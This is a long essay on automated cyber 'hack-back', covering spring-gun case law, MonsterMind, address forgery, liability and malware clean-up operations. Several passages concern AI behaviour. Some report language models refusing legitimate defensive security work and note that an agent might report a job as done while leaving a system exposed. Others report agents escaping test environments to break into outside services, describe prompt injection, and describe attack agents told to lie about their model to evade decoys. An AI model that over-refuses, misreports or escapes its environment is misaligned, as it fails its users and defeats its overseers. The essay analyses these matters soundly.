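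Justice Larson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had skipped the question of intent. Both Brineys testified that they meant to frighten intruders, and Edward said he hadn't expected the shot to go through the door so hard. Larson wanted a new trial in which the jury would decide whether they had meant to injure anyone seriously. If they had not, he would have held them liable only for negligence. He also thought it intolerable for a burglar to collect punitive damages for an injury he suffered while committing a crime. That objection is fair, but the Brineys' claim that they meant to frighten people is harder to believe, because Edward never explained why he had used a loaded shell.

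Larson suggested that any different policy should come from the legislature. Iowa's statutes now restrict owners more than he wanted. The Iowa Code's *Defense of property* (2016) allows reasonable force against criminal interference with property, but not the use of any spring gun or trap "left unattended and unsupervised". Under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), a section that dates from the state's 1979 code, anyone who sets a trap that is meant for people and can cause serious injury commits a crime. The offence depends on what the trap can do, so wanting only to scare burglars is no defence.

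### What the owner could do in person

The principle behind *Katko* appears in an earlier English case, *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). After thieves took tulips and roots worth £20 from Holbrook, he set a spring gun in his walled garden without posting a notice. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, adds that the garden was a mile from his home. Bird, who was nineteen, went in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him above the knee. Bird won the case. His claim depended on whether he had had notice of the gun, but Mr Justice Burrough also gave a more general reason. He said Holbrook would have had no right even to detain Bird if he had been present, and "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly."

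Section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs, applies the same idea to machines. An owner may not do through a device what he could not do in person. The Restatement (Second) keeps this rule under the same number. According to the passage Moore quotes, an owner who could not lawfully shoot a trespasser after telling him to leave does not gain that right by putting up a sign about the gun. Likewise, a company would not gain a right to retaliate by threatening it on its login page.

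The principle also permits some force. In *Pierce v. Commonwealth*, a 1923 Virginia case, the judge told the jury that a man may set a trap against a violent felony if the trap's probable consequences are no worse than what he could rightfully do himself. Pierce had a spring gun in his shoe repair shop, and it killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door.

William Prosser, whose treatise Moore relies on, considered a spring gun lawful only against people whom the owner, if present, would have been free to injure in the same way. His test therefore depends on who actually walked into the trap, whereas the Virginia instruction depends on what was likely when the owner set it. Suppose a company has good grounds to expect that its autonomous defence system will strike only attackers, and the system then strikes a clinic. The company has an argument under the Virginia wording but none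 under Prosser's. Rothbard, who made no allowance for honest mistakes, would presumably side with Prosser.

### Why a device gets no more latitude

Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, show what a device lacks by first describing the limits on an owner who is present. He may use only mild force against a harmless intruder, unless the intruder resists. He may use deadly force only if he reasonably fears death or serious injury and cannot prevent it otherwise. He must also warn the intruder first, unless a warning would obviously be useless or dangerous.

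A spring gun can do none of this. It cannot tell a burglar from a lawful visitor, and Moore's list of earlier cases includes one in which a gun killed a boy at the window of a chili stand. A firefighter who opened the Brineys' bedroom door would have been shot, as Katko was. The gun also cannot use less force on a child than on a robber, tell anyone to leave, or hold its fire when someone begs it to. Bohlen and Burns thought a watchdog only slightly better, since it recognises only the most frequent lawful visitors. Software that learns an office's normal traffic and flags everything else has a similar weakness.

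Their other reason, which does not depend on the limits of machines, is that no interest in property can equal the interest that a person and society have in life and limb. Writing in 1926, they added that society needs its citizens as "fighting men and workers".

Bohlen and Burns accept some devices that cannot distinguish between trespassers. Courts let owners top a wall with broken glass or put up barbed wire, although either can injure a lost walker as well as a thief. The injuries are slight, and people expect such barriers, so the barriers deter most trespassers without hurting them. Bohlen and Burns also accept an unusual device if it threatens no serious injury, does harm in proportion to the value of the property, and comes with adequate warning.

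Like barbed wire, an automatic account lock does little harm to the innocent people it sometimes stops, such as a clerk working late. Software that wipes remote machines is closer to the shotgun, and so is a decoy that strikes back at whoever opens it.

### A device that can see and warn

Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, asks what *Katko* means for newer machines. He describes a promotional video in which a hooded man peers through a building's windows. Two security robots roll up, the man runs away, and a drone follows him. Unlike a hidden shotgun, these robots warn people just by arriving.

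An AI defender can do more than a spring gun on its own network. It can read an intruder's commands and compare them with what the account's owner usually does. It can also send a message to the intruder's screen, lock him out if he carries on, and stop when he leaves. The complaints that a device cannot warn or adjust its force are therefore much weaker here. The complaint about recognition is weaker too, because the defender can check its logs before it acts.

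All of these complaints become strong again once the defender acts on somebody else's machine. It may have only an address, which reveals little more about the person at the other end than the spring gun's wire revealed about Katko. A warning may reach an attack program that ignores it, or a hijacked computer whose owner is asleep.

Better recognition would not have made the shot lawful, even if the Brineys' gun had used a camera to identify Katko as the man who had robbed the house before and had correctly valued the jars. The gun in *Katko* did hit the sort of person it was set up to hit, and the owners lost because nobody may cripple a man to protect fruit jars.

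It is less clear how much of this applies to computers. The rule about life and limb covers injuring people to protect property, but wiping a disk usually destroys one person's data to protect another's. So the rule applies directly only when somebody's safety depends on the remote machine, as with the hospital pump. In other cases, the software may do only what the owner could lawfully do at his own keyboard. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not let him break into the remote machine, so he can't have software do it for him, however accurate the software is. On the libertarian view, he could do whatever passes the four tests, and the same limit would apply to his software.

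### Telling defence from attack

A defender that may strike only attackers needs to distinguish attack from defence, and the two can look very similar. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined a related ability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. It analysed 2,390 requests for help from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, and they counted deflections and uselessly vague advice as refusals too.

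The models refused 12.2 percent of the requests. Claude refused 19.5 percent, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest. They refused requests for system hardening most often, at 43.8 percent. System hardening means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. They also refused 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware, but none of the requests to read logs.

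Stating that the work was authorised made the models refuse more often. The refusal rate was 21.8 percent when students mentioned that they were on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, and 11.6 percent when they did not. Removing such statements from the same tasks brought the rate down to 13.7 percent. The models refused half of the requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authority. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to refuse more often after such claims because attackers make them too. This is reasonable in a way, since the models had no means of checking the claims.

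The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models refused. A classifier that used a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authority scored 0.572. This suggests the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests rather than to a short list of forbidden words, but they still weren't identifying who was asking or why.

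This is only indirect evidence about hacking back. The study has no requests from real attackers, so it measures false alarms but not how often the models would have helped an attacker. Refusing to answer a student is also very different from wiping a stranger's disk. All three models date from 2024, but the problem continued after that. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the model Hugging Face preferred for investigating the breach, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help. The company switched to a model whose weights anyone can download.

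A refusal at least harms no bystander, although Campbell and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent might leave a system exposed while reporting the job as done. Judging by resemblance would be more dangerous in software with permission to strike, because a researcher's scan also resembles an attacker's. Claims of authority are also a problem. Eviction depends entirely on who has the owner's permission, and operators typically tell an agent about its permission in a sentence of its instructions. Anyone can write such a sentence, so a credential that the system can verify would be a better basis.

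### Stopping a strike

Edward Briney could have unhooked the wire on any day in the five weeks before Katko came, but he could not stop the shot because he was miles away when the door opened. The owner of an AI defender is in much the same position if it has an off switch but nobody is watching it.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for how much control people have over such systems. It combines five ratings, each between 0 and 1. The ability to override the system in real time counts for 30 percent of the total, understanding the system and predicting its actions count for 25 percent each, and having time to intervene and being able to audit its actions afterwards count for 10 percent each.

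Nayak and colleagues argue that autonomous defence systems often have no real-time override by design, because they are built for speed, and so score low for override. They did not measure this in any real defensive system, because the government tools they found all leave each action to an analyst and so were not autonomous enough to score. The only defensive system they scored is hypothetical, and it gets 0.95 for override because they gave it a kill switch. Any measured contrast comes from eleven real operations, including Stuxnet and NotPetya, that governments or security companies have attributed to states. None of those scores above 0.61 for override, and these ratings are the researchers' own estimates.

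The argument is still a good one, and the arithmetic makes it stronger than Nayak and colleagues say. With their weights, a system that nobody can override scores at most 0.70, even if it is perfect in every other respect. Their pass mark is 0.875 when a target is 85 percent likely to be civilian, and it rises with that likelihood. A defender too fast for anyone to stop would fail however well its makers understood it. They admit that the weights are illustrative, but someone who wanted to pass such a system would have to give override much less weight.

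They consider roughly that, with a separate standard for defence that gives more weight to prediction and audit. This standard would suit an account lock, which an administrator can undo, but not a wipe, because a later audit can only record what the software destroyed. For anything irreversible, a person needs to step in before the software acts, and the presidential memorandum of August 2026 requires written approval for each operation.

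### Who answers for a wrong strike

Katko sued the people who had set the gun, and there was little doubt at the trial that they were the right people to sue. A spring gun does only one thing, and the Brineys chose it. Moore quotes the US Supreme Court's explanation that such an owner has expected the trespasser and "prepared an injury", so his position is no better than if he had fired the gun himself. An AI defender, by contrast, may respond in a way its owner never thought of. It may also be one company's model inside another company's tool, perhaps run by a third company.

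Happe and colleagues discuss this for agents that do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system to find its weaknesses. They begin with the law on principals and agents. Someone who delegates a task to an autonomous system stays responsible for what it foreseeably does, and can never pass all of that responsibility to the maker of the tool or model. They assume the makers did not hide a backdoor or malicious instructions in their products.

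Happe and colleagues then consider a wider theory from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which by default holds everyone who causally contributed to a harm fully responsible, whatever they intended. The developers of the tool and the model would then be responsible for a wrong strike alongside the company that used it. They doubt that this is always fair. Suppose a tool-maker builds the best available safeguards into an agent to keep it from attacking systems outside its assignment. Later the user swaps in a more capable model, or the provider upgrades the old one, and the new model gets around the safeguards in a way that nobody could have predicted. Blaming the tool-maker would mean holding it to a duty that no one could have met when the agent was built. The tool-maker still contributed to the harm, but is much less to blame for it.

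The example is convincing within its limits, but it will excuse fewer and fewer people. Happe and colleagues themselves report that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into outside services. A tool-maker who has read about this can foresee that a stronger model may get past today's safeguards, even without knowing how. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that makes the model follow his instructions instead of its operator's, is also foreseeable. If planted text makes a defender attack a stranger, the attacker is mainly to blame, but whoever gave the defender the power to strike shares some of the blame because the risk was known.

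The fairest way to divide the blame seems to be by who controlled the change. A company that installs a new model should test the whole system again before letting it act, and is at fault for the result if it doesn't. If the provider changed the model without telling anyone, the provider bears much of the blame. A security firm that runs the defender for a client is responsible for the settings it chose, and the client is responsible for ordering a system that could strike other people's machines.

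Someone whose disk a defender has wiped by mistake cannot be expected to work out which company's component failed, so she should be able to claim from the company that deployed the defender, which can then pursue its suppliers. The company will probably argue that it never meant to harm her. Larson wanted intent to count when the injured person was a burglar, but even he agreed that it should make no difference when the person was a mere trespasser, because a child or another innocent person might set off the device. The owner of a hijacked computer has a stronger claim than a burglar or a trespasser, since she never went near the company's property.

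## MonsterMind: an automatic strike at a forged address

In August 2014, Wired described a secret American programme that could have done this kind of harm to people in other countries. The journalist James Bamford had interviewed Edward Snowden in Moscow. Snowden, a former contractor, had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic surveillance agency. He told Bamford that the NSA was working on a system codenamed MonsterMind, which would respond automatically to foreign cyberattacks.

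Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* reprints Wired's main passage on the program. MonsterMind would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated known or suspected attacks and block any attack it found from entering the country, as other programs had done for decades. It would also fire back automatically, without anyone's approval. Snowden objected that attackers often forge the origin of an attack or route it through innocent countries. Somebody in China could make an attack look Russian, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital."

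Almost everything the public knows about MonsterMind comes from Snowden. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* attributes the account to his interviews and describes the programme as "in the works". SecurityWeek's *NSA Has New Cyberwarfare Tool, Snowden Documents Show* credits a leaked document and reports that Wired reviewed some of the files, but it doesn't quote any of them. The NSA declined to comment, and the public doesn't know whether it ever finished, used or dropped the system. The published passage also doesn't specify what firing back would have meant, which could be anything from a stop command to a wiped disk.

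Even so, the description is detailed enough to apply three of the four tests. MonsterMind fails the target test, because a pattern of traffic shows that an attack is happening but not whose machine it comes from. It also does poorly on the timing and gentleness tests, because it would already have blocked the attack before firing back. A supporter could answer that disabling a blocked attacker's machine protects his next victim, but that defense holds only if the machine is his. Nobody can apply the proportion test without knowing what the system would have fired back.

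Snowden also told Bamford that, according to an intelligence officer, NSA hackers tried in 2012 to get into a core router at a large Syrian internet provider so that they could read the country's traffic. They broke the router instead, and Syria lost its connection to the internet. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this story and the MonsterMind passage as the interview's two new revelations (Schneier (2014), *New Snowden Interview in Wired*). The story is second-hand, but if it is true, skilled people with time to prepare broke a router they only wanted to monitor. Software that strikes back within seconds at a machine it has never examined seems more likely to do the same, so its designers can't assume that a response will be non-destructive just because they meant it to be.

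Snowden also thought MonsterMind would violate people's rights before it struck back at anyone. It would have to analyse all traffic entering the United States to pick out hostile traffic, which would mean intercepting private communications without a warrant or any suspicion. A company that watches only its own network avoids this problem because the traffic is addressed to it, but it sees much less, usually just the last stretch of an attack's route.

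### How attackers hide where they are

The computer that sends a packet writes the sender address on it. Networks use the destination address to deliver the packet, and many never check whether the sender address is genuine. Forgery works best with connectionless traffic, in which a computer sends data without first setting up a connection. A single packet can then be a complete request, and its sender address is no better evidence of its origin than the return address on an envelope.

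Web pages, e-mail and remote logins mostly use two-way connections. To open one, the caller sends a packet, the other computer replies with a random number, and the caller has to send back a number based on it. The reply goes to whoever really holds the address, so a forger never sees it and would have to guess one number out of about four billion. A completed connection therefore rules out simple forgery and shows that someone who could receive traffic at that address took part. It doesn't show who that was, whether the machine's owner knew, or whether the traffic started there.

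In a reflection attack, the traffic comes from innocent servers. The attacker sends small requests to public servers, such as those that look up domain names, and gives his victim's address as the sender. The servers send their replies, which can be many times larger, to the victim. The addresses in the victim's logs are genuine, but the servers were only answering what looked like ordinary requests. Checking for forgery doesn't help the victim, because the forged packets went to the servers. If he strikes back, he damages machines that other people rely on to use the internet, and the attacker can switch to different ones.

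An attacker who uses a relay machine doesn't have to forge an address. He works from a computer he has taken over, or sends his traffic through services that hide addresses. Weinberg (2025), in *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution*, mentions Tor (a volunteer network that passes traffic through several servers), virtual private networks and chains of proxy servers. Every connection in such a chain is genuine, so the defender completes a two-way connection with the last machine but can't see the ones behind it. To find the previous machine, the defender needs logs from the owner of the last one, and may have to repeat this in several countries. Software that treats a completed connection as proof of guilt will always blame the relay instead of the attacker's own machine.

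Weinberg assumes that the defender knows neither the attacker's address nor his route, and proposes getting the attacker to reveal himself. The defender takes a file that an intruder is likely to steal and adds a beacon, a hidden link that contacts the defender's server when somebody opens the file. This is much gentler than the spyware Georgia used, but it only shows where someone opened the file, and stolen files also reach buyers, journalists and security researchers. Weinberg's list of passive methods also includes files designed to crash the software an attacker uses to analyse them. That method does not seem passive, and it would crash a researcher's software just as easily.

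Attackers can also plant false clues in malware to mislead investigators who have a copy of it. In February 2018, a program called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts at the security company Kaspersky noticed that it wiped files in much the same way as a program from Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea. They considered this weak evidence, but the part that wiped files also had exactly the same "Rich header" as the Lazarus program. Microsoft's development software automatically adds this header to record the tools used to build a program, so two programs with the same header ought to come from the same developers.

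The analysts then checked whether the header matched the program it was in. The header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, Microsoft software from the 1990s, but the program referred to a component that didn't exist then and contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus program. The analysts also found a version of the wiper with a genuine header, compiled less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

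According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), a grand jury charged six officers of Russian military intelligence over this and other attacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks* reports that prosecutors called the attempt to blame North Korea a failed "false flag". The charges, which are only accusations, came 32 months after the attack. Securelist's analysts had found the matching header within four days but held back because it seemed too good to be true. Software that compared headers with a database would have reported Lazarus immediately and with high confidence. Even a correct match would only have suggested who wrote the program, not which machine a defender should strike.

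### Setting a defender on someone else

An attacker can use an automatic defender as a weapon. He works out what kind of traffic triggers it, which is easy if it runs decoys that anyone can find, and sends that traffic with his victim's address forged as the source. The defender then strikes the victim, and the strike seems justified based on its logs. The attacker never contacts the victim's machine and doesn't need to be able to break into it.

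Someone attacked Tor in a very similar way in October 2024. Hosting companies began to receive complaints that Tor's servers were scanning other people's computers. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), a post on the Tor Project's blog, reports that an attacker had sent out opening packets with the addresses of Tor servers as their forged senders, to set off automated complaints. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) adds that the attacker aimed the packets specifically at decoys and at networks whose detection systems send such complaints.

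Hosting companies blocked or suspended some of the servers, and a few went offline for a while, although Tor's users were not affected. Volunteers and the security firm GreyNoise found the source of the packets and got it shut down on 7 November, eighteen days after the complaints started.

The complaints should have looked suspicious, because the attacker mostly chose servers that pass traffic along inside Tor and have no reason to contact outside computers. Osservatorio Nessuno also describes complaints about failed logins. A login attempt requires a completed connection, so there were none if the attacker sent only forged opening packets, as gus reports. Many of the complaints came from one security company. A 2024 message on the Tor Project mailing list quotes the company's later remark about "the need for a swift way to identify spoofed IPs", which the writer took as an admission of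 its mistake.

The damage was small because the automatic response was only a complaint. Somebody at the hosting company could read it and ask the customer about it, though gus says some people refused to investigate. If the detection systems had attacked automatically, as MonsterMind was supposed to, the same packets would have been enough to bring down servers, with nobody checking for a mistake first.

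A defender can prevent the easiest version of this trick by ignoring traffic that doesn't come over a completed connection. The attacker then has to control a machine at the address he wants struck, or find one that will relay his traffic. An intruder who has got into a hospital's computer could damage it himself, but he might prefer a foreign government to do it, especially if he wants to start a quarrel between two countries. That would explain why someone in China might make an attack look Russian.

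The trick becomes more dangerous when the victim also has an automatic defender. Suppose an attacker forges company A's address in an attack on company B, and B's system strikes A. A's system then detects a real attack, over a genuine connection, from a machine that belongs to B. Since Rothbard makes no allowance for honest mistakes, B is the initiator, and a strike by A would pass the target test. Both systems have followed their instructions, and they can keep striking each other long after the attacker has left.

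### Acting without knowing

Rothbard puts the burden of proof on the defender but doesn't say how sure the defender has to be. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher and libertarianism's best-known academic advocate, proposed a rule about this in chapter 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974). He called it an epistemic principle of border crossing, where the border is the limit set by a person's rights. If an act would violate someone's rights unless some condition holds, a person who doesn't know that the condition holds may not act. Wiping a stranger's computer violates his rights unless, among other things, he is the attacker, so a defender that doesn't know whether he is the attacker may not wipe it.

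Nozick, who was mainly thinking about private punishment, concluded that someone who punishes a guilty man on unreliable evidence shouldn't have done so, even though he hasn't violated the man's rights. That conclusion doesn't follow from Rothbard's rule. The Brineys' shotgun, which hit a thief only by luck, is a good example of what worried Nozick.

The natural reply is that no defender is ever certain. A householder who meets a stranger in his kitchen at night may be looking at a drunk neighbour who came in at the wrong door. If he had to rule out every such possibility, he could never defend himself.

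Nozick's principle still lets people defend themselves, because it requires knowledge, not certainty, and people ordinarily claim to know things they could conceivably be wrong about. He also gave a weaker version, partly to avoid disputes with sceptics who deny that anyone knows anything. It requires a person to have checked the condition from the best position he could feasibly get into. The householder meets this requirement, since he has seconds to act and can't check any better in the dark. MonsterMind wouldn't meet it, because it would already have blocked the attack, and its operators could have used the time to find out whose machine it would strike.

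Philosophers disagree about whether acting on a belief requires knowledge. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley think that when a choice depends on whether something is true, a person may treat it as a reason for acting only if he knows it. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* notes that the controversial claim is that nothing less than knowledge is enough. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argue that knowing something becomes harder when more depends on it, as *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. Of two people with the same evidence, only the one with less at stake may be in a position to know. This seems right for networks. A strange login at three in the morning may be enough evidence for a company to lock a clerk's account, but it is not enough to wipe a computer in another country.

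### How often an accurate system hits the wrong owner

Suppose a system detects 10,000 attacks, of which 6,000 arrive through relay machines and 4,000 come straight from the attackers' own computers. It recognises 95 percent of the relays and does not strike them. (The PlugX and BrickerBot cases raise the separate question of whether a defender may strike a relay it has recognised.) The system correctly approves strikes in response to 90 percent of the direct attacks.

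The system fails to recognise 5 percent of the 6,000 relays, so it strikes 300 innocent owners. It also strikes 3,600 attackers, so about 7.7 percent of its 3,900 strikes hit the wrong person. More generally, the share of wrong strikes is r(1 − s) / (r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c), where r is the share of attacks that come through relays, s is the share of relays the system recognises, and c is the share of direct attacks it clears for a strike.

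| Attacks through relays | Relays recognised | Direct attacks cleared | Innocent owners struck | Attackers struck | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 90% | 300 | 3,600 | 7.7% |
| 60% | 99% | 90% | 60 | 3,600 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 90% | 1,200 | 3,600 | 25.0% |
| 60% | 99% | 50% | 60 | 2,000 | 2.9% |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 400 | 1,800 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 450 | 900 | 33.3% |

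The error rate depends heavily on the share of attacks that come through relays, which the defender cannot control. With the same software, the error rate rises from 7.7 to 33.3 percent when that share goes from 60 to 90 percent. Denning and Strawser say only that most attacks come through hacked machines, so 60 percent could be too low. At 90 percent, the system would have to recognise about 99.9 percent of relays to keep wrong strikes below 1 percent. The more cautious setting in the fourth row might spare most of the innocent owners, but it would let half of the direct attackers go.

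These figures understate the system's error rate because they assume every attack it detects is real. Suppose it also scans a million harmless connections and wrongly flags one in a thousand as an attack. If it approves strikes on 90 percent of those 1,000, it hits another 900 innocent owners, and the error rate in the first row rises to 25 percent.

These figures also assume that attackers don't adapt. An attacker who learns which relays the system fails to recognise will use those. If he adds 1,000 attacks through such relays to the original 10,000, 1,300 of the system's 4,900 strikes, or about 27 percent, will hit innocent owners. An error rate measured before the system is switched on is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform against someone trying to make it fail.

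In the first row, 92.3 percent of strikes hit attackers, which is twelve attackers for every innocent owner. Someone who only adds up benefits and harms could reasonably accept that ratio only if a wrong strike does less than twelve times as much harm as a correct strike does good. But a correct strike does little good once blocking has stopped the attack, and a wrong one could shut down a hospital.

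Nozick would have rejected this calculation. *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he treated rights as side constraints, which means nobody may impose a loss on one person because others will gain more. That person has only his own life, and other people's gains don't make up for his loss. The 300 owners therefore have the same complaint no matter how many attackers the system stops.

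Rothbard's rule condemns the 300 wrong strikes, while Nozick's condemns all 3,900 unless the system knew in each case that the machine was the attacker's. A high average accuracy doesn't give it that knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be almost certain before the draw that it will lose, but he doesn't know it. Similarly, software that is right 99 percent of the time may have no information specific to the machine it is about to strike.

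So probably no single percentage works for every response. A reasonable suspicion is enough to lock an account, but before a defender destroys anything on someone else's machine, it should have evidence about that machine, such as a hosting company's records showing that the attacker rented it. Traffic patterns can't provide this evidence, and collecting it takes longer than an automatic strike allows.

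### Identifying the model behind an attack

When an AI agent carries out the attack, a defender can now often work out which model it is. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify the attacking model and its harness rather than who is behind the attack. The harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs its commands.

Some decoys let an agent through only if it gives information about itself. One poses as a server that hands out access keys for electricity substations. The agent has to state which model it runs on before the server will respond. It then has to write short texts, such as an entry for an operator's log, to get the keys. Agents often give their real model because the request looks like a technical formality. If an agent gives no believable model name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models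 by counting short sequences of letters.

Pasquini and colleagues had 15 models attack the decoys. On two of the decoys, the combined method identified the right model in 90 to 92 percent of runs, even when the samples didn't include the agent's kind of task or its harness. Most of this accuracy came from the names the agents gave. Their writing alone was enough to identify the model in only 36 to 54 percent of runs.

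Another decoy identifies the harness without prompting the agent for information. It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out, and it leaks passwords that some harnesses partly hide from the model. If the agent then tries to log in with a shortened password, its form reveals which harness the agent is using. This method worked in 92 percent of runs with four harnesses.

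An attacker can tell his agent to give a false name. When the researchers tested this with six models on one task, the agents gave the false name in 92 percent of runs, and the accuracy of declared names dropped from 95 to 8 percent. The accuracy of identification by writing fell only from 81 to 77 percent, but 77 percent may be optimistic, because writing alone was right only about half the time on the same decoy with all 15 models. Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model, which brought the accuracy of the two methods combined back up to 79 percent. But all the false names in the test belonged to models they had no samples from. An attacker who used the name of a model they did have samples from would get past this check, since the program would accept the name without looking at the writing.

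The method has advantages over tracing an address. An agent can't get through the decoy without a two-way connection, so forged packets can't produce a false identification. Its writing also passes through relay machines unchanged, which might help a defender connect attacks from different addresses. A company that hosts the model might be able to find the customer's account in its records. This won't work if the attacker runs a downloadable model on his own hardware, so investigators may have to rely on his mistakes. In a campaign described by Pasquini and colleagues, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the model as DeepSeek because the attacker had accidentally exposed his logs and settings.

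A defender can't tell from any of this whose computer the agent is running on. Many people use the same model with the same harness, and any of them could be working through a hijacked machine. In a small trial on real attacks, one decoy identified DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, a combination the researchers had not prepared for. A defender can use that identification to anticipate the next kind of attack, but it isn't enough to choose a machine to strike.

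## PlugX and BrickerBot: attacks through innocent people's machines

A defender may trace an attack correctly and find that the machine belongs to somebody uninvolved. It must then decide whether it may do anything to a computer whose owner is also a victim. Governments and individuals have already interfered with innocent people's machines. In 2003 an unknown programmer released a worm that repaired strangers' Windows machines. In 2017 a hacker destroyed insecure cameras and routers so that criminals could not use them. In 2024 governments deleted spyware called PlugX from thousands of private computers.

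### Telling PlugX to delete itself

PlugX lets a hacker remotely browse a Windows computer and copy its files. The version discussed here also spreads to other computers through USB sticks. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the FBI believes the Chinese government pays. The group's targets included European shipping companies, Asian governments and Chinese dissidents.

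Every computer infected with PlugX contacted a server at one fixed address for commands. By September 2023 the server no longer responded, and the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Sekoia's *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reported that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses were still contacting it every day. PlugX barely checked who sent the commands, so anyone else who gained control of the server's address could have taken over all the infected machines.

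The researchers found two ways to clean the machines. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which one short reply from the server could trigger, but an infected USB stick would stay infected. The other way was to send a new program that would also clean any stick plugged in at the time. That program would have moved the owner's files around on the stick and deleted data the worm had collected there. Aimé and Meslay called this second method "very intrusive".

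The Hacker News (2024) reports that, because of the legal complications, Sekoia let each country's police and security agencies decide whether to use either method. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected addresses, 22 showed interest in cleaning the machines, and ten went ahead, mostly with the gentler method. The Paris prosecutor's office launched the operation in July 2024. Over the whole campaign, the server sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly eleven per address, perhaps because many computers shared an address or were reinfected by a USB stick.

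The FBI asked a federal court in Pennsylvania for warrants. A rule of criminal procedure lets one judge authorise remote searches of computers across the country if someone has damaged them without authorisation and they are in at least five judicial districts. The warrants treated PlugX as evidence and as a tool of the crime, so deleting it counted as a seizure. The FBI worked with French police, who by then had access to the server. It requested the IP address of each computer that contacted the server and sent the self-delete command only to those in the United States. PlugX then removed its own files and the settings that started it with Windows. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect legitimate files. The warrants did not let agents copy any of the owners' documents.

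Under nine warrants covering the period from August 2024 to 3 January 2025, the operation deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The department reported no damage to any of them. However, it would probably have heard of damage only if an owner complained, and most owners didn't know that PlugX was on their machines.

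Nobody told the owners beforehand. The FBI asked the court to delay notice until 11 January 2025, because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware and do more harm. This was a weak reason by December 2024, since Sekoia had described the server publicly in April, the French had announced their operation in July, and the hackers no longer controlled the address the infected machines were contacting. The FBI planned to post a public announcement and to send notices to internet providers, which would pass them on to customers. Owners who do not read the FBI's website, and whose providers did not pass on the notice, may still not know about the operation.

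### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

The Blaster worm spread through Windows computers in August 2003, and a second worm, Welchia, followed about a week later. Welchia got in through the same flaw as Blaster, tried to remove Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch for the flaw, restarted the computer, and then looked for more machines to enter (The Register, 2003). OODA Loop reports that somebody launched it anonymously, apparently to repair Blaster's damage. Its author had no authorization and did not notify the computers' owners.

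Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) reports that Welchia reached hundreds of thousands of computers. On any single computer, it did roughly what a careful administrator would have done. But each copy searched for new machines by sending small packets to see which addresses answered, and thousands of copies doing this at once jammed their networks. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* adds that when too many computers in a company downloaded the patch at once, the downloads could also bring down the network. A manager at the security company Symantec told ITWeb that Welchia, which was supposed to clean up after Blaster, was preventing administrators from doing so.

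The side effects reached people who had never heard of either worm. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported that Air Canada passengers in Vancouver queued while staff checked them in by hand, and that Welchia interfered with Kentucky's computers for Medicaid, food stamps and child support. Welchia also brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers nearly to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). In September the State Department's system for checking visa applicants stopped for nine hours after it detected a virus, during which nobody could get an American visa. Officials did not publicly name the virus, but a message to embassies said that Welchia had been found in one facility.

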